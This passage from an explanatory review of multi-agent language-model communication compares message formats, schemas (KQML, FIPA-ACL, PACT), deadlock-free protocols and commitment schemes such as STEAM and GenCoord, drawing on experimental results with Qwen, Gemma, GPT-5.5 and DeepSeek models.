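If the agent with the manual speaks first, it has to send nearly everything. There are 2ᴷ possible manuals, but K − 1 bits allow only 2ᴷ⁻¹ different messages, so at least two manuals must produce the same message. Those manuals differ in some entry, and a receiver that needs that entry will get it wrong for one of them. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) include a proof that the number of bits still grows in proportion to K when the agents may use randomness and make occasional errors. If the agent with the code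 speaks first, it needs about log₂ K bits, and the reply needs one. For 64 entries, that is 7 bits instead of 64, and for 1,024 entries, 11 instead of 1,024.

Chu and Shen tested 100 manuals, half with 16 entries and half with 64, and allowed 64 delivered tokens. Both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code asked first. When a program sent entries in order without knowing the code, they answered 74 correctly. Only seven entries fit within the token limit, and these included the right one in 29 cases, so many of the correct answers were yes-or-no guesses. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods scored 100.

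The advantage depended on a wasteful format. Each entry looked like "E017=1" and took more than seven tokens. If the agents agree on the order of the entries, the sender can leave out the codes and write the answers in hexadecimal, which packs four yes-or-no answers into one character. A complete table of 64 entries and the question then took at most 33 tokens, and the reader answered every question correctly without anyone asking first. This doesn't contradict the theory, which counts bits, because one token can carry several bits. With larger tables, even the compact version outgrew the 64-token limit. Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers, out of 25 for each size, were:

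| Entries in the table | Ask first, 64 tokens | Compact table, 64 tokens | Compact table, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 256 | 25 | 22 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 25 | 18 | 22 |

Asking first reduces the number of tokens delivered but requires more model calls and more processing. In the main test, it delivered 28 tokens per question instead of 61, but needed three model calls instead of one, and Qwen3.5-27B processed about 12,200 tokens instead of 4,700. With 1,024 entries, the model processed 42,600 tokens, about eight times as many as with the compact table. When messages take time, asking first also delays the answer, because the question has to arrive before the reply can be sent.

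An agent may also fail to ask. Gemma left the error code out of 32 of 50 exchanges, usually by sending an empty message. It answered 35 questions correctly, compared with 37 when the program sent entries in order. In the 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry reached the reader, the answer was always correct. A designer could prevent this omission by having software attach the code.

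The lookup task also assumes that the asker knows exactly what it needs. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied less tidy decisions built from real contracts, tax cases, company filings, medical papers and software. For each decision, they identified a minimal set of key facts that settles it and divided these facts among the agents. On 59 finance problems with two Qwen3 models, a coordinator asked one participant at a time for specific information. The team succeeded 65.5% of the time when each participant had one key fact, and 37.3% of the time when one participant had all but one of the key facts.

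The coordinator nearly always called on the right participants, but its questions were often too narrow to bring out everything they knew. Park and colleagues replaced every question with "It is your turn to contribute" and kept the same order of speakers. Success rose to 71.5% when each participant had one key fact and to 64.1% when one participant had nearly all the key facts. An agent that doesn't know what its partner has seen should therefore ask an open question, or add one to its specific request.

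### Using what arrives

A complete message can still leave the receiver with work to do. The compact table of 1,024 entries fitted within the 256-token limit, so the reader received all of it, but Qwen3.5-27B answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. To find entry 700, the model has to locate the 175th character and decode the last of the four answers packed into it. It could use up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning. When Chu and Shen raised this limit to 32,768 and kept the prompts identical, it answered all 25 correctly. The difference is only three answers, but it fits a task in which a denser message moves effort from the sender to the reader.

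Agents also fail to use information in ordinary debates. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which open models reached a wrong answer, on subjects including medicine, finance and programming. Using labels assigned by language models, they found failures to correct or recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates. That figure is high partly by definition, since a debate that ends wrongly has left some error uncorrected. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%, but agents persisted with a wrong view of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and only 8% of the successful ones.

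Irrelevant messages can stop a receiver from using relevant ones. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.5 on 44 tax problems, giving all the key facts to two participants and none to the others. Teams succeeded 69.9% of the time when the uninformed participants had no documents, and 21.2% when they had background documents to discuss. The documents raised the uninformed participants' output from about 371 tokens per discussion to 1,396, while the informed participants still wrote about 204. When Park and colleagues deleted the uninformed participants' messages and had the model decide again from what remained, the success rate rose back to 68.9%.

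This is strong evidence that the extra messages caused the harm, because the key facts and the messages reporting them stayed the same. It doesn't show whether the cause was the length of the extra messages, their content or contradictions between them. The harm also appeared with GPT-5.5, so it wasn't limited to weak models.

A sender can also help by doing some of the receiver's reasoning. Park and colleagues took finished discussions and added sentences that drew correct inferences from the key facts without stating the final answer. When the same model discussed and decided, success rose by 14.6 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 17.7 for Qwen3-235B. When GPT-5.5 decided from those models' discussions, the gains were 5.7 and 8.2 points. Such a sentence would add no information for a perfect reasoner that already had the facts, but it can help a language model. It can therefore be worth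 sending "the dam release will flood the bridge" even after the receiver has learned about the river and the dam.

### How long a message needs to be

Chu and Shen's tasks leave much of this untested. Every question had a yes-or-no answer, and the agents knew the rules that generated the evidence. The evidence came as separate, labelled facts, so no agent had to notice an important detail in a long document. In the tests of factual messages, software copied the chosen facts exactly, so agents couldn't misquote them. The team also made only one decision, so messages couldn't arrive too late and facts couldn't go out of date.

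TeamGym tests the first four of these conditions more realistically, although it doesn't penalize agents for the time they take either. Across eight models and twelve collections of documents, teams that received the key facts in separate pieces succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than a single model that had them all. When the agents had to find the facts in the original documents, success fell by another 19.9 points.

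Park and colleagues also varied the maximum length of a message, using 24 problems about contracts and 29 about lawsuits. Each participant read its documents, wrote a private note, and then wrote a message from the note. A coordinator questioned the participants and made the decision. The success rates below average over three limits on the length of the note:

| Message limit, in tokens | GPT-5.5, all problems | GPT-5.5, contracts | GPT-5.5, lawsuits | Qwen3-32B, contracts | Qwen3-32B, lawsuits |
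|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 55.3% | 76.4% | 37.9% | 76.4% | 2.3% |
| 64 | 68.5% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 76.4% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 78.6% | 77.8% | 79.3% | 86.1% | 3.4% |
| 256 | 75.5% | 79.2% | 72.4% | 76.4% | 2.3% |

For GPT-5.5, raising the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens increased success by 23 points, and raising it further didn't help. Almost all of the gain came from the lawsuits, where success doubled. On the contracts, 32 tokens were nearly enough. Qwen3-32B failed almost every lawsuit problem at any message length, so length wasn't the cause. The right limit therefore depends on the task and the model.

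The low scores at 32 tokens may also reflect how the limit worked. Software cut off messages that ran over, which happened in about 93% of GPT-5.5's episodes at 32 tokens, 57% at 64 and 23% at 128. A message cut off mid-sentence may lose its most important fact, which an agent that planned for 32 tokens could put first.

Limiting what participants could read made much less difference. On the lawsuits, GPT-5.5 teams succeeded 86.2% of the time when participants could read everything and 82.8% when each could read only 16 new tokens before its turn, a difference of one problem. Those 16 tokens didn't cover the coordinator's question, but the coordinator, which had to combine the facts, could still read every message in full.

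## Which fields should a message have?

If software cuts a message off after 32 tokens, the receiver gets only what the sender wrote first. A schema lets the designer choose what comes first and what the sender must include. Designers of software agents have written schemas since the early 1990s. The older schemas mostly specify how to handle a message and leave its content open, while PACT, a recent format for language models, specifies what the content must include.

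### KQML and FIPA-ACL

KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research programme on sharing knowledge between programs, funded by the US defence agency ARPA. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) describes a message as a performative, which labels the message's purpose, and a set of named fields. To ask for the price of IBM shares, an agent uses the performative `ask-one` and the content `(PRICE IBM ?price)`. Other fields name the receiver, the language of the content, and the vocabulary that defines its symbols. To get every matching answer, the agent uses `ask-all` instead, and to get continuing updates, it wraps the query in `subscribe`.

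Separating a message's purpose from its content lets programs handle messages whose content they can't interpret. KQML software reads the content only to find where it begins and ends. It can still deliver a query, or pass it to an agent that has offered to answer queries of that kind.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body of companies and universities, later developed a similar language, FIPA-ACL. In its standard for message structure, FIPA (2002) lists thirteen fields:

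- the performative;
- the sender, the receiver, and the agent to reply to;
- the content;
- the language, encoding and vocabulary of the content;
- the conversation's protocol and identifier, a tag for replies to quote, the tag of the message this one answers, and a deadline for replying.

Only the performative is mandatory. Of the thirteen fields, only the content describes the world, and FIPA leaves its form to the designer.

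In a companion standard, FIPA (2002) defines 22 purposes. "The box is in the kitchen" is an `inform`, "fetch the box from the kitchen" is a `request`, and "I'll fetch the box if you search the bedroom" is a `propose`. Each calls for a different response. B can believe the `inform` or not, agree to or refuse the `request`, and accept or reject the `propose`.

### Meanings that no one could check

FIPA defines these purposes by what the sender believes and intends. Robot A may `inform` B that the box is in the kitchen only if

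1. A believes that it is;
2. A intends B to believe it too;
3. A does not already believe that B knows whether it is true.

The third condition is an early but weak rule against redundancy. It doesn't require A to find out what B knows, and it doesn't depend on what the message costs. It allows A to inform B even if A is almost sure that B has already seen the box.

To choose the right label, A also has to estimate what B believes. FIPA has `confirm` for a receiver that is unsure of something true, and `disconfirm` for one that believes, or thinks likely, something false. If A thinks that B expects to find the box in the bedroom, A should use `disconfirm` to correct that. Two messages that send B to the same room can therefore need different labels, depending on B's beliefs, which A can't observe.

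Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, objects that no one can test whether an agent follows such a standard. The syntax is trivial to check, but checking an `inform` requires establishing that the sender believes the content, and no one knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions, as FIPA defines them, to an arbitrary program. If agents from two companies misunderstood each other, no one could use the standard to determine which agent had violated it.

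Wooldridge proposes to define knowledge by the states of a program instead. A program knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation where the program's memory could look as it does now. Suppose a robot sets a variable to 1 only when it detects the box in the kitchen, the detector never errs, and no one moves the box. Then the robot knows where the box is whenever the variable is 1, and a tester can prove this from the code.

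No one can carry out such a proof on the billions of weights in a language model. But a language-model agent works from text, which software can store. In symbolic C-WAH, for example, a program could block any `inform` about an object that has never appeared in the sender's lists of visible objects. This would check the sender's evidence, which is probably more useful to the receiver than checking its belief.

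### Five ways to pass on an agent's output

Language models can usually tell a request from a report without a label. But an agent may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before reaching a result, and its designers have to decide which part the other agents should read. *What Should Agents Say?* compares five common choices in two team layouts, using Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

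In the first layout, two agents answer a question using ten paragraphs split between them. Each agent gets one paragraph it needs and four distractors, so neither can reliably answer alone. The questions come from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two datasets that require combining facts from different texts. In the second layout, a Planner, a Critic, a Refiner and a Solver work in a fixed order on mathematics, science and common-sense questions.

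| What the other agents receive | Split evidence | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Full output, including reasoning | Expensive and not the most accurate | Most tokens at every model size, clearly behind the best |
| Output written with reasoning mode off | Good | Weak |
| Conclusion only | Much weaker | Fairly good |
| Short summary | Good in some 8B runs, worse with larger models | Good in some 8B runs, worse with larger models |
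| Artifact only, such as the plan or critique | Often the most accurate, at about three times the tokens | Good with larger models, weaker with 8B |

A conclusion is enough in the pipeline because the fixed order supplies the context. Whatever the Refiner receives from the Critic is a critique. Two agents with split evidence have no such order, so each needs to be told what the other has found and still lacks. Artifacts usually contain the right information, but agents that sent only artifacts talked for more turns. *What Should Agents Say?* suggests that removing the surrounding text also removed the cues agents use to recognise that they have finished.

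The result for reasoning mode doesn't isolate the effect of message length, because turning reasoning off shortens the message and also makes the agent think less before writing it. A Planner that doesn't reason may produce a worse plan, and forwarding that plan in full would not help. The other four choices are better tests of what to pass on.

### ACTION, STATE and RESULT

PACT (Protocolized Action-state Communication and Transmission) gives each message three fields. ACTION is what the sender has done or what the next agent should do. STATE is the evidence behind the message, such as an observation or tool output. RESULT is the product, such as a fact, a revised plan or an answer.

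In an ordinary team, software adds an agent's whole output, yₜ, to the shared history, Hₜ, so that

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ yₜ,

where ⊕ means adding to the end. PACT puts a conversion, Π, in between:

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ Π(yₜ, oₜ, rₜ).

Here oₜ is what the agent observed and rₜ is its role. The agent can reason at any length, but only the three-field record enters the history. Because PACT shortens each message before any agent reads it, the earlier history stays the same and the agents keep their caching discount.

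In one illustration, two agents have to work out which of two magazines began first. An agent passes on about 480 tokens without PACT and about 40 with it. The shorter message contains a request for the other magazine's founding year, the sentence from the agent's own paragraph, and the year 1844. Nearly all of the saving comes from removing private deliberation, which makes up at least 420 of the original 480 tokens. Replacing the remaining chatty paragraph of about 60 tokens with fields saves perhaps 20 more. A team whose software already keeps reasoning private can expect a much smaller saving.

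### PACT's results

The main experiments compare PACT with three other ways for a team to communicate. In Chain of Agents, each agent reads only the latest message. In TextMAS, agents write freely and keep the full history. In multi-agent debate, four agents answer separately, revise their answers over three rounds, and vote. The scores below are F1 on HotpotQA with split evidence, with total tokens per problem in brackets. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer.

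| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Agents | 68.6 (7,281) | 54.8 (6,782) | 54.2 (5,871) |
| TextMAS | 59.5 (9,384) | 45.8 (8,652) | 50.1 (8,857) |
| Debate | 69.6 (13,520) | 48.4 (12,133) | 60.3 (12,258) |
| PACT | 69.9 (6,704) | 56.8 (5,996) | 61.5 (4,821) |

PACT also had the best score and the fewest tokens on 2WikiMultiHopQA at every model size. In the pipeline, the average accuracy over four benchmarks was:

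| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Agents | 67.2% (28,191) | 68.7% (21,874) | 71.8% (21,939) |
| TextMAS | 61.1% (26,884) | 66.2% (24,805) | 68.0% (32,762) |
| Debate | 69.2% (107,196) | 71.1% (101,890) | 73.6% (99,676) |
| PACT | 69.5% (24,187) | 71.2% (19,759) | 73.7% (19,083) |

*What Should Agents Say?* reports that PACT uses 38.7% fewer tokens on average. The nine pipeline comparisons give the same average, but the reduction was about 12% against Chain of Agents, 24% against TextMAS and 80% against debate. Debate uses many tokens, so including it accounts for most of the average. The comparison with Chain of Agents is the most relevant to a designer who has already stopped agents from rereading everything, and there PACT was also about two percentage points more accurate.

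The pipeline is a weaker test of the three fields than the split-evidence task, because the order of roles already shows what each agent should do. PACT can therefore leave out part of ACTION in the pipeline and send something closer to a bare artifact. Oddly, the 8B model scored higher than both larger models on the split-evidence task. The larger models may have given longer answers, and F1 penalises extra words. Whatever the cause, scores from different model sizes are hard to compare.

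An ablation on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B tests the fields directly:

| Fields | F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ACTION, STATE and RESULT | 69.9 | 6,704 |
| STATE and RESULT | 64.9 | 6,826 |
| ACTION and RESULT | 65.2 | 6,741 |
| RESULT only | 64.3 | 7,571 |

Removing fields shortened the messages but increased the computation per conversation, because the agents had to do more work to reach an answer. STATE and ACTION also seem to help more together than separately. Adding STATE to RESULT gained 0.6 points, adding ACTION gained 0.9, and adding both gained 5.6. The HotpotQA evaluation used 7,405 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger gain. It is less clear why either field adds so little without the other, but the prompt may have suited three fields better than two.

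### Two coding systems

*What Should Agents Say?* also tests PACT in OpenHands and SWE-agent, two systems in which a language model repairs software by reading files, editing them and running tests. Before each tool call, the model writes a summary with three fields: the action required, the state observed and the effect planned. A program then cuts the model's earlier turns to these summaries and the tool calls, but keeps the tools' outputs in full. The evaluation used Qwen3-14B on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from GitHub.

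With PACT, OpenHands solved 115 problems instead of 97, and the tokens used per solved problem fell from 3.82 million to 3.43 million, but its total use rose from about 371 million tokens to 394 million because it solved more problems. SWE-agent solved 121 instead of 128, while its input fell by half, from 314.6 million tokens to 156.0 million. If separate runs vary independently, both changes in the number of solved problems are small enough to be chance, but the drop in SWE-agent's input is too large to be.

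In both systems, a single agent works in a loop and rereads its own earlier turns. The results therefore show that an agent can work from a short record of what it did, without rereading its reasoning, but a partner that never saw the files might need more than that record. The agent also had all the tool outputs, so STATE may have mattered less than it would between two agents.

### One message in three forms

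In the search for the medicine box, A could send B an ordinary sentence:

> I've just looked round the kitchen and I think I saw the medicine box on the counter, so don't bother with the bedroom.

In FIPA's notation, with the content in the logic language Prolog, A could send:

```
(inform
  :sender (agent-identifier :name A)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name B))
  :content "in(medicine_box, kitchen)"
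  :language Prolog)
```

As a PACT record, the message might be:

```
ACTION: B should fetch the medicine box from the kitchen.
STATE: At step 14, A saw what looked like the medicine box
       on the kitchen counter.
RESULT: The medicine box is probably in the kitchen.
```

All three fit within C-WAH's limit of 500 characters, so there they would take the same number of steps.

The sentence includes A's doubt, the exact spot and a hint about the bedroom. But it omits who should fetch the box, so both robots might go, or neither. It also omits when A saw the box, and nothing in the format would have prompted A to include either detail.

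The labelled message is the easiest for software to use, because a program can add the fact to B's map without calling a model. But the message leaves out the counter, A's doubt and the hint, because its content has room for only an object and a place. The label makes clear that A is reporting and not asking for anything, so B still has to work out what to do. A could instead send a `request` to fetch the box from the kitchen, which would settle who goes but leave out how A knows the box is there.

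The PACT record shows B who fetches the box and how good the evidence is. If B has just seen someone carry a box out of the kitchen at step 20, it can tell from the step number in the record that A's report is out of date. But the record repeats the kitchen in all three fields and uses more words than the sentence. PACT saves tokens when it replaces a long output, but not a single line.

Its definition of ACTION is also too loose. The field can hold either what the sender has done or what the next agent should do, so "search the bedroom" might mean that A has searched it or that B should. The coding version avoids this ambiguity by calling the field "action required". A designer could do the same, or add a field for the agent who should act.

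None of the three forms guarantees that a message is sufficient. In the connector problem, an agent could write a 50% chance of a match under RESULT and fill in the other fields with equally uninformative text. The STATE field helps only if the agent uses it to report the connector type.

### What a program can check

With fixed fields, software can check that a message has a receiver, that the place is one of the rooms in the house, and that the step number isn't in the future. It can return an invalid message to its sender to correct, which takes another model call. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out that older theories of coordination assume well-formed messages, while a language model produces something close to the expected form most of the time.

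Agents can send valid messages in an order that leaves the team stuck, so checking each message on its own is not enough. If A waits for B to report on the bedroom before moving, and B waits for A to report on the kitchen, both wait forever, which is called a deadlock. FIPA's standard warns that using its language without an agreed conversation protocol is "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

One way to write such a protocol is as a message sequence chart, which has a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a programming language based on these charts. The designer writes one program for the whole team, naming the sender and receiver of every message and the one agent that makes each decision. A tool called ZipperGen then derives a separate program for each agent.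 Each send and its matching receive come from the same line of the original program, so neither can be missing, and the sender's data has the type that the receiver expects. Bollig and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that the derived programs cannot deadlock.

In their example, a Planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review. If it does, a human Reviewer sends a critique to an Orchestrator. Either way, an Executor carries out the plan and sends the Orchestrator its result. The Executor may finish before the Reviewer has opened the plan. An Orchestrator that handled messages in the order they arrived could take the result first and get stuck, because its program is written to process the critique first. ZipperGen prevents this by having the Planner send one more message, which tells the Orchestrator whether to wait for a critique.

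Such control messages are often unavoidable. Suppose A checks cupboards until it decides to stop, and B must do one job for each cupboard. B can't see A's decisions, so A has to signal each one, and ten cupboards take eleven signals, including the one to stop. Software can send and read these signals without calling a model, so they need not use tokens, but they can still add delay. B can't infer from silence that A has stopped, because the channels in this system have no time limit and a missing signal may only be late. If messages always arrived one step later, B could treat silence as the signal to stop.

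A language model can also write the team's program during the task. ZipperGen checks the program's syntax and types, and the guarantee against deadlock then applies to it too. But the program may still never finish. A loop that runs until two agents agree will run forever if they never do, so the designer still has to limit the number of rounds.

The proof assumes only that each call to a model returns data of the right type. In the example, the critique is a string of text, so "looks fine" and a careful review both have the right type. A message about the hall lamp can be true, have valid fields and arrive at the right moment, but still be useless to B. A program would need information about what B is about to do to check whether the message is relevant.

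Software can partly check whether a claim is true by comparing it with the sender's recorded observations. This catches a claim about a box that A never saw, but not an outdated claim about a box that someone has moved since A saw it. The check also fails once agents rephrase each other's messages. For example, A reports a white box in the kitchen, a second agent passes this on as probably the medicine box, and a third drops the "probably". Each message is valid and differs only a little from the last. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call this semantic drift and regard it as a failure with no equivalent in the classical theories. A field that names the original observer and the step at which it made the observation would at least let the last reader go back to A.

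### Closed fields or room for the unforeseen

The main choice in designing a schema is how much to leave open. Suppose the robots' messages have one field for an object and one for a place, and A finds the kitchen door locked. No field can hold "locked", so A must either leave this unreported or send "door, kitchen", which B may not understand. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, describe this problem with KQML and FIPA-ACL. A small standard set of message purposes rarely fits the variety of real applications, so developers add meanings of their own and don't document them. Chopra and Singh recommend that each application define its own set.

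A schema can be closed in some respects and open in others. KQML lets developers add performatives. FIPA lets them add fields whose names begin with "X-", but receivers don't have to interpret these fields in any particular way, so an agent can't rely on an unfamiliar receiver to act on them. PACT fixes its field names but lets agents write anything in the fields. The benchmark MASBench also uses a three-part message. The system GenCoord is stricter and uses executable messages.

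*A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine protocols in active use. All the ones for communication between agents accept messages that mix structured data with free text. Most of the nine offer several schemas to choose from, and two let the agents negotiate a schema as they go. But negotiation also uses tokens. If two agents use 1,200 tokens to agree on a format that saves 60 tokens a message, they break even after 20 messages, counting only the tokens they write.

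For a team with one designer, the simplest message format has a few closed fields and one optional field for notes. The closed fields hold whatever software must act on, such as the object, the place and who is to fetch it. The notes field holds information that doesn't fit the closed fields, such as a locked door. But language models tend to fill any space they have, and the whole team then rereads every note in each later round. The prompt should therefore tell them to leave the field empty unless a note would change the receiver's next action, and software can cap the field's length.

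The STATE field should be required but accept "unknown" as a value. An agent that is allowed to skip the field can leave out evidence its partner needs, as Gemma often did with the error code. But an agent that must fill it in may invent an observation when it has none, unless it can answer "unknown".

Designers can also use the notes field to see what the schema lacks. If a tenth of the notes are about locked doors, the next version should have a field for obstacles, with "locked" as one of its permitted values. A program can then plan a route around the door without needing a model to read anything.

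## Can an agreed division of work replace further messages?

A schema makes each message more useful, but a team can also try to reduce the number of messages it needs by agreeing early who does what and in which order. If robots A and B agree that A will search downstairs and B upstairs, neither has to ask where the other is going next. Such an agreement is a commitment, a statement of what each agent must do for the other and by when. Reaching one also takes messages, and both agents may keep following the plan after it stops making sense.

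### Contracts for separate jobs

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how processors in a network can hand out work without a central controller. A processor with a job to hand out, called the manager, announces it to the others. The announcement briefly describes the job and states the abilities it requires, the information a bid should contain and the deadline for bidding. Idle processors that qualify send bids, the manager awards the contract, and the winner reports the result when it finishes. The manager can cancel the work by sending a termination message.

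Between the award and the report, the two processors hardly need to communicate. But with three bidders, one job takes six messages: an announcement, three bids, an award and a report. If each message takes 2 steps, as it did for the robots, that is 12 steps. A manager that already knows who should do the job can skip the bidding and send the award directly. This still takes three messages (the award, the contractor's acceptance and its final report), or 6 steps, so A shouldn't contract out a job if doing so would save the team only 5 steps. Smith favours fairly large jobs for this reason.

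The protocol works best when jobs are relatively independent, as when two robots search different floors. It works less well when one robot can't start building until its partner delivers the planks.

### The duty to tell a partner

When one agent's work depends on another's, it needs to know whether the other is still doing its part. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, illustrate this with a convoy of two drivers, in which A leads B towards B's home until B recognises the way. Suppose each driver intends to stay in the convoy for as long as the other does. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. If A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and make other plans. The convoy can break up even though both drivers still want it to continue.

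Their solution is a joint commitment. Each agent stays committed until both know, and know that the other knows, that the goal has been achieved, has become impossible or has lost its purpose. An agent that discovers one of these privately can stop working on the goal, but must then tell its partner.

This duty lets an agent treat silence as a reason to carry on. Suppose the robots' search takes up to 20 steps. If each robot reports to the other after 5, 10 and 15 steps, they send six messages, which take 12 steps in total. Under a joint commitment, the robot that finds the box sends one message, which takes 2 steps. The other robot may waste a few steps before the message arrives, but it doesn't have to keep checking.

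The theory assumes that the agents can always reach this shared knowledge eventually. But if B's radio fails, A will keep searching after B has found the box. The theory also doesn't weigh the cost of telling a partner against the benefit.

### Selective announcements in STEAM

Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), implemented joint commitments in a system called STEAM and tested it on simulated helicopter pilots. An earlier version of the pilots followed coordination rules written for particular situations and failed whenever something unexpected happened. One commander ended a battle and flew home without telling its company. In another case, a scout crashed and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

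In STEAM, a leader proposes each team activity, and the members begin once everyone has confirmed. Any member that learns that the activity is finished, impossible or pointless announces this, along with facts the team needs for its next activity. A pilot that sees an enemy tank, for example, cancels the flight plan and gives the tank's position. If a member can no longer do its part, the others look for a replacement, and if there is none, they abandon the activity together.

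Announcing everything would take many messages, so an agent speaks only when

τ × C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that its teammates don't already know, C_mt is the penalty for poor coordination if they don't, and C_c is the cost of the message. This is the value-of-information rule again, applied to news about the agreement. STEAM uses rough values of low, medium and high instead of exact numbers.

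Teams that always announced changes sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as STEAM's selective teams on the same missions. A team that sent messages only when the penalty was high got stuck on its way to the battle. In a transport mission, a team that sent only one or two messages succeeded, but it failed when Tambe made some of the helicopters arrive late. The agreement could replace further messages only while events followed the plan.

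### A crafting order in GenCoord

In *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write the division of work in a form that software can execute. A GenCoord proposal lists, in order, the sender's own jobs and the jobs it asks its partner to do, whereas a PACT record might contain a request to the next agent in ordinary prose.

In one test, two Minecraft agents, A and B, must supply a crafting table. Either could craft it, but the task's rules assign the crafting to one of them. Only A knows what the customer ordered, and only B knows who has to craft it. A should hand over planks if B has to do the crafting, or the finished table if A does.

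Suppose the rules assign the crafting to A. The agents reach an agreement and carry it out in six steps:

1. A's model guesses that B should do the crafting and writes a proposal. SELF lists A's jobs, REQ lists the jobs requested of B, and ">" means "then". In slightly simplified notation:

```
SELF obtain(8 planks) > deliver(8 planks, to B)
REQ  B: craft(1 table) > deliver(1 table, to order chest)
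```

2. A program on B's side compares the request with the rule that only B can see. It can accept, reject or make a counteroffer from a fixed set of alternatives. Here, it asks A to craft the table before handing it over.

3. A's model revises the proposal:

```
SELF obtain(8 planks) > craft(1 table) > deliver(1 table, to B)
REQ  B: deliver(1 table, to order chest)
```

4. Another program checks that the two lists are compatible. They must agree on who hands over what, how many, to whom and where, and neither agent may have to wait for something that depends on its own later work. The revision must also follow the counteroffer. If everything fits, the proposal becomes a commitment.

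5. The agents carry out their jobs using ready-made skills, and software reads their inventories to confirm that B has received the table.

6. B puts the table in the order chest, and the software checks that it is there.

The commitment is conditional because B can't deliver a table it doesn't have. Zhu and colleagues write an obligation as C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome). With H for verified receipt and T for the finished order, the two obligations are

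C(A, B, always, H) and C(B, A, H, T).

A owes B the handover from the start, and B owes A the rest once A has handed over the item. The receipt remains valid even if the item later disappears. In the version where B crafts, for example, A has still kept its promise after B turns the planks into a table.

In most of the other tests, the sender already knows the right division of work, so no counteroffer is needed. The request contains the receiver's whole job, which a program can carry out without calling a model.

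The agents can stop sending messages after agreeing on a division of work partly because the software can read both inventories. In the convoy, B has to signal that it knows the way home. Two household robots would likewise need a sensor or another message to confirm that a job was done.

### Keeping the wrong promise

Agents can do everything they agreed to and still fail at the task. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure fulfilment and task success separately. Agents fulfil a commitment if the handover and the promised outcome both happen. They succeed at the task only if, in addition, the right agent did each job and the outcome is what the customer ordered.

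In a test of the difference, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received an initial proposal followed by the wrong reply from its partner. Over 480 trials, the agents formed 403 commitments and fulfilled them all, but never completed the right task. This was largely a result of the design, since the wrong reply always assigned the crafting to the wrong agent. With the correct reply, DeepSeek formed 419 commitments, all of which led to success, and failed to produce an acceptable revision in the other 61 trials.

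Agents also made wrong commitments without being misled. In another experiment, they had to infer the right division of work from an ordinary description of the task. The senders ranged from trained models with 0.8 billion parameters to simple text-matching programs. Across 10,240 trials, the agents formed 9,732 commitments and fulfilled 9,715, but only 7,534 matched the task. So nearly all the failures after an agreement came from agreeing to the wrong work.

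A stronger model can make fewer of these errors. Given 640 new descriptions, DeepSeek chose the right division of work in 3,839 of 3,840 attempts, while the best small model was right 95.9% of the time. But each description had only two possible answers, and a real order might allow many more.

### Where the time savings come from

Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of reaching a commitment, using Qwen3.5-0.8B models trained separately for each. One used the compact SELF and REQ notation. Another put the same information into JSON, a common data format, with full field names such as "requested_plan". In the free-form version, the agents discussed the task in prose and then wrote down their agreement in a structured form. All three completed every one of 128 test tasks. On a separate set of 40 tasks, the costs were:

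| Format | Tokens written | Median time to commitment | 
|---|---|---|
| Compact notation | 79 | 2.27 s |
| JSON | 268 | 7.07 s |
| Free-form discussion | 266 | 7.13 s |

The compact notation cut the median time to commitment by 68.2% compared with free-form discussion. JSON saved almost no time, even though it had the same fields as the compact notation, because the model had to write more than three times as many tokens. The free-form total includes the structured agreement at the end, so part of it comes from writing the plan twice.

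Reaching an agreement was a small part of the job. In the 128 test tasks, the median time to finish, including the physical work, was 24.9 seconds with the compact notation and 30.1 seconds with free-form discussion, a difference of 17.4%.

DeepSeek gave a similar result without special training. Its prompts contained four worked examples, and the dialogue version again ended with a structured agreement. Agents using the compact notation completed all 768 tasks, and agents using dialogue completed 766. Dialogue took 276 output tokens, compared with 100 for the compact notation. In a separate timing test, the compact notation cut the mean time to commitment by 30.4%, from 6.17 to 4.29 seconds. The reduction was smaller than with the small models, perhaps because DeepSeek ran on a remote service, and shorter messages don't reduce network and service delays.

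These comparisons don't show that commitments reduce the number of messages, because the agents made commitments in every version. DeepSeek averaged 2.12 model calls with dialogue and 2.00 with the compact notation, so its savings came mostly from writing less in each call. Testing whether commitments reduce messages would require a comparison team that agreed only on the next action and talked again after each one.

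There is better evidence that a complete request can replace the receiver's reasoning. When a program, rather than a second small model, carried out the request, the mean time to commitment fell from 2.35 to 1.57 seconds. The agents succeeded in 125 of 192 trials with either receiver. The program couldn't correct bad requests, but the model didn't correct any either.

### Committing further ahead

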